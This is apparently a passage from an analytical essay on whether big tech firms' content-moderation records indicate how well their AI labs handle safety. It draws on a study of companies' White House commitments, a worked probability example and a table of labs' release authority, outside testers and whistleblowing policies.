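A second comparison relies on published promises instead of expert opinion. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

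OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Meta and Amazon (67% each). The average was 53%. xAI did not sign the commitments, so it has no score. As in the index, the two labs without a platform did best and Google finished ahead of Meta. Companies score higher in both comparisons if they publish more, so the two are not independent.

One of the 30 questions was whether a company had empowered its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot start-up, passed. Both included trust and safety checks in their pre-launch model reviews and had authorised their teams to block malicious users.

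Inflection had no social platform and scored 37% overall. Meta and Microsoft failed the question despite years of moderating platforms, and so did OpenAI, the top scorer. The question is the closest either comparison comes to measuring whether trust and safety staff have influence over AI models, and neither having a platform nor scoring high overall reliably predicted the result. But a company failed if it had published too little, so some that failed may have had influential teams they never described.

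Published evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents some child sexual exploitation from being detected, but they rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other conduct counted against it. Eight months after their evidence ended, Reuters revealed what Meta's chatbots could say to children.

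One pattern in the study is too strong to dismiss as luck, which is that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models, scored higher than all ten other companies. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, a split this clean would happen about once in 8,000 times. The pattern is partly circular, because companies earned a point for sharing information on risks largely by belonging to the Forum. The firms that joined are also larger and may publish more.

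### Why three firms cannot establish a correlation

An outsider might rank Google's moderation first, Meta's second and X's last. That ranking is debatable, but it matches the order of the three firms' labs in the summer 2026 index.

The match is weak evidence. Three firms can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The match is also recent, since xAI was slightly ahead of Meta in winter 2025. And comparing moderation with six domains in two editions gives a dozen chances to find an order that fits.

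Microsoft would make a fourth firm, but the Institute does not grade it. With four firms, the rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. They would match perfectly or differ only by a swap of two adjacent firms one time in six.

Using scores instead of ranks does not solve the problem. With three firms, even a correlation of 0.99 would fail the usual test of statistical significance. The number of firms needed to detect a correlation of 0.5, which would be strong for research of this kind, is approximately

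3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(0.5))² = 3 + (2.80 ÷ 0.549)² ≈ 29

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a correlation that really exists.

Researchers could add a few companies, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, since both build large AI models. But far fewer than 29 firms have both a big platform and an advanced AI lab. Measuring the same firms every year would help less than it seems, because Meta's record in 2026 is not independent of its record in 2025. Researchers would learn more from events that changed one record without directly affecting the other, such as a lab getting a new head while the platform's managers stayed.

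### A worked example of updating

A moderation record can be useful to an outsider even if nobody can measure how useful it is. In an invented example, half of all labs are weak, meaning that they handle severe risk badly. Of the weak labs, 70% belong to firms with poor moderation records, compared with 40% of other labs.

Out of 100 labs, 50 are weak, and 35 of those have a poor record behind them. Of the other 50, 20 do. So 55 labs have a poor record behind them, and 35 of the 55 are weak:

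P(weak | poor record) = 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.20) ≈ 0.64

Learning that a firm moderates badly raises the chance that its lab is weak from 50% to 64%, and learning that it moderates well lowers the chance to 33%, since 15 of the remaining 45 labs are weak. A firm's record can therefore help decide how closely to look at its lab, but it doesn't come close to showing whether the lab is weak, because more than a third of the labs at firms with a poor record are not.

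The result depends on the gap between the 70% and the 40%, which is probably too large for severe risk but more plausible for product harm.

Now suppose the outsider learns something about the lab itself, such as that its safety staff have no power to delay a release. If this is true of 80% of weak labs and 20% of others (these figures are also invented), the chance that the lab is weak rises from 50% to 80%.

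The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. If safety staff do have that power, the chance that the lab is weak falls to 20%, and a poor moderation record raises it only to 30%. This assumes that the two facts are independent once we know whether the lab is weak. If one owner is responsible for both, the moderation record adds even less, because it partly repeats what the fact about the lab already shows.

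### Direct evidence about the labs

The Future of Life Institute collected several facts of this kind about the leading labs. The table shows them as they stood in early June 2026. The last column is the Institute's score out of 10 for the quality of each lab's whistleblowing policy.

| Lab and model | Who can stop a release | Outside testers named | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Chief executive and the official in charge of the policy; the board and a trust must also approve in some cases | Britain's AI Security Institute | 5.7 |
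| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unclear | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 5.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | 5.4 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Two executives; the board's power is unclear | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | 4.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Unclear | None | 1.0 |

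The labs rarely disclose the size of their safety teams, which makes them hard to compare. The Institute asked each company how many technical staff work mainly on AI safety, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how large they were. Outsiders know the size of xAI's team only because former employees told reporters. Even an accurate count could mislead, because a small team that tests models before launch may matter more than a much larger one whose advice managers ignore.

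Authority to block a release is more informative, because it determines what happens when safety staff and product managers disagree. OpenAI has an internal safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can override its recommendations, and a board committee can then reverse the leaders' decision. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals already posing similar risks. These are formal powers, and an actual delay, such as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, is stronger evidence.

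The value of outside testing depends on who tests, when, and what they may publish. The Institute asked for testers with no financial ties to the company, and Meta listed Scale AI, in which it owns a large stake. Google pays its testers but says payment never depends on what they conclude. It publishes its own summary of their findings. OpenAI reported no financial ties to the two government institutes but said outside tests finished only after many of its staff were already using the model. Meta said its tests came before wide internal use, a difference in timing that looks important after the Hugging Face attack.

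None of the nine companies had asked independent experts to check its safety evaluations of these models. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. But the audit will cover whether a company met its obligations, including those in its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

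Whistleblower protection matters because employees may be the only people who know that a lab has skipped a test. The Institute scored each policy on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy covers breaches of the safety framework. It gave no points where it found no information, so xAI's score of 1.0 partly reflects missing information. All five labs scored zero for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation.

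A company with a good policy can still treat its critics harshly. Meta scored 4.7, yet it obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case may be better evidence about Meta's lab than most of the company's moderation record, even though it doesn't involve AI models. A researcher who leaves the lab would probably deal with the same company lawyers, and may think of her before speaking out.
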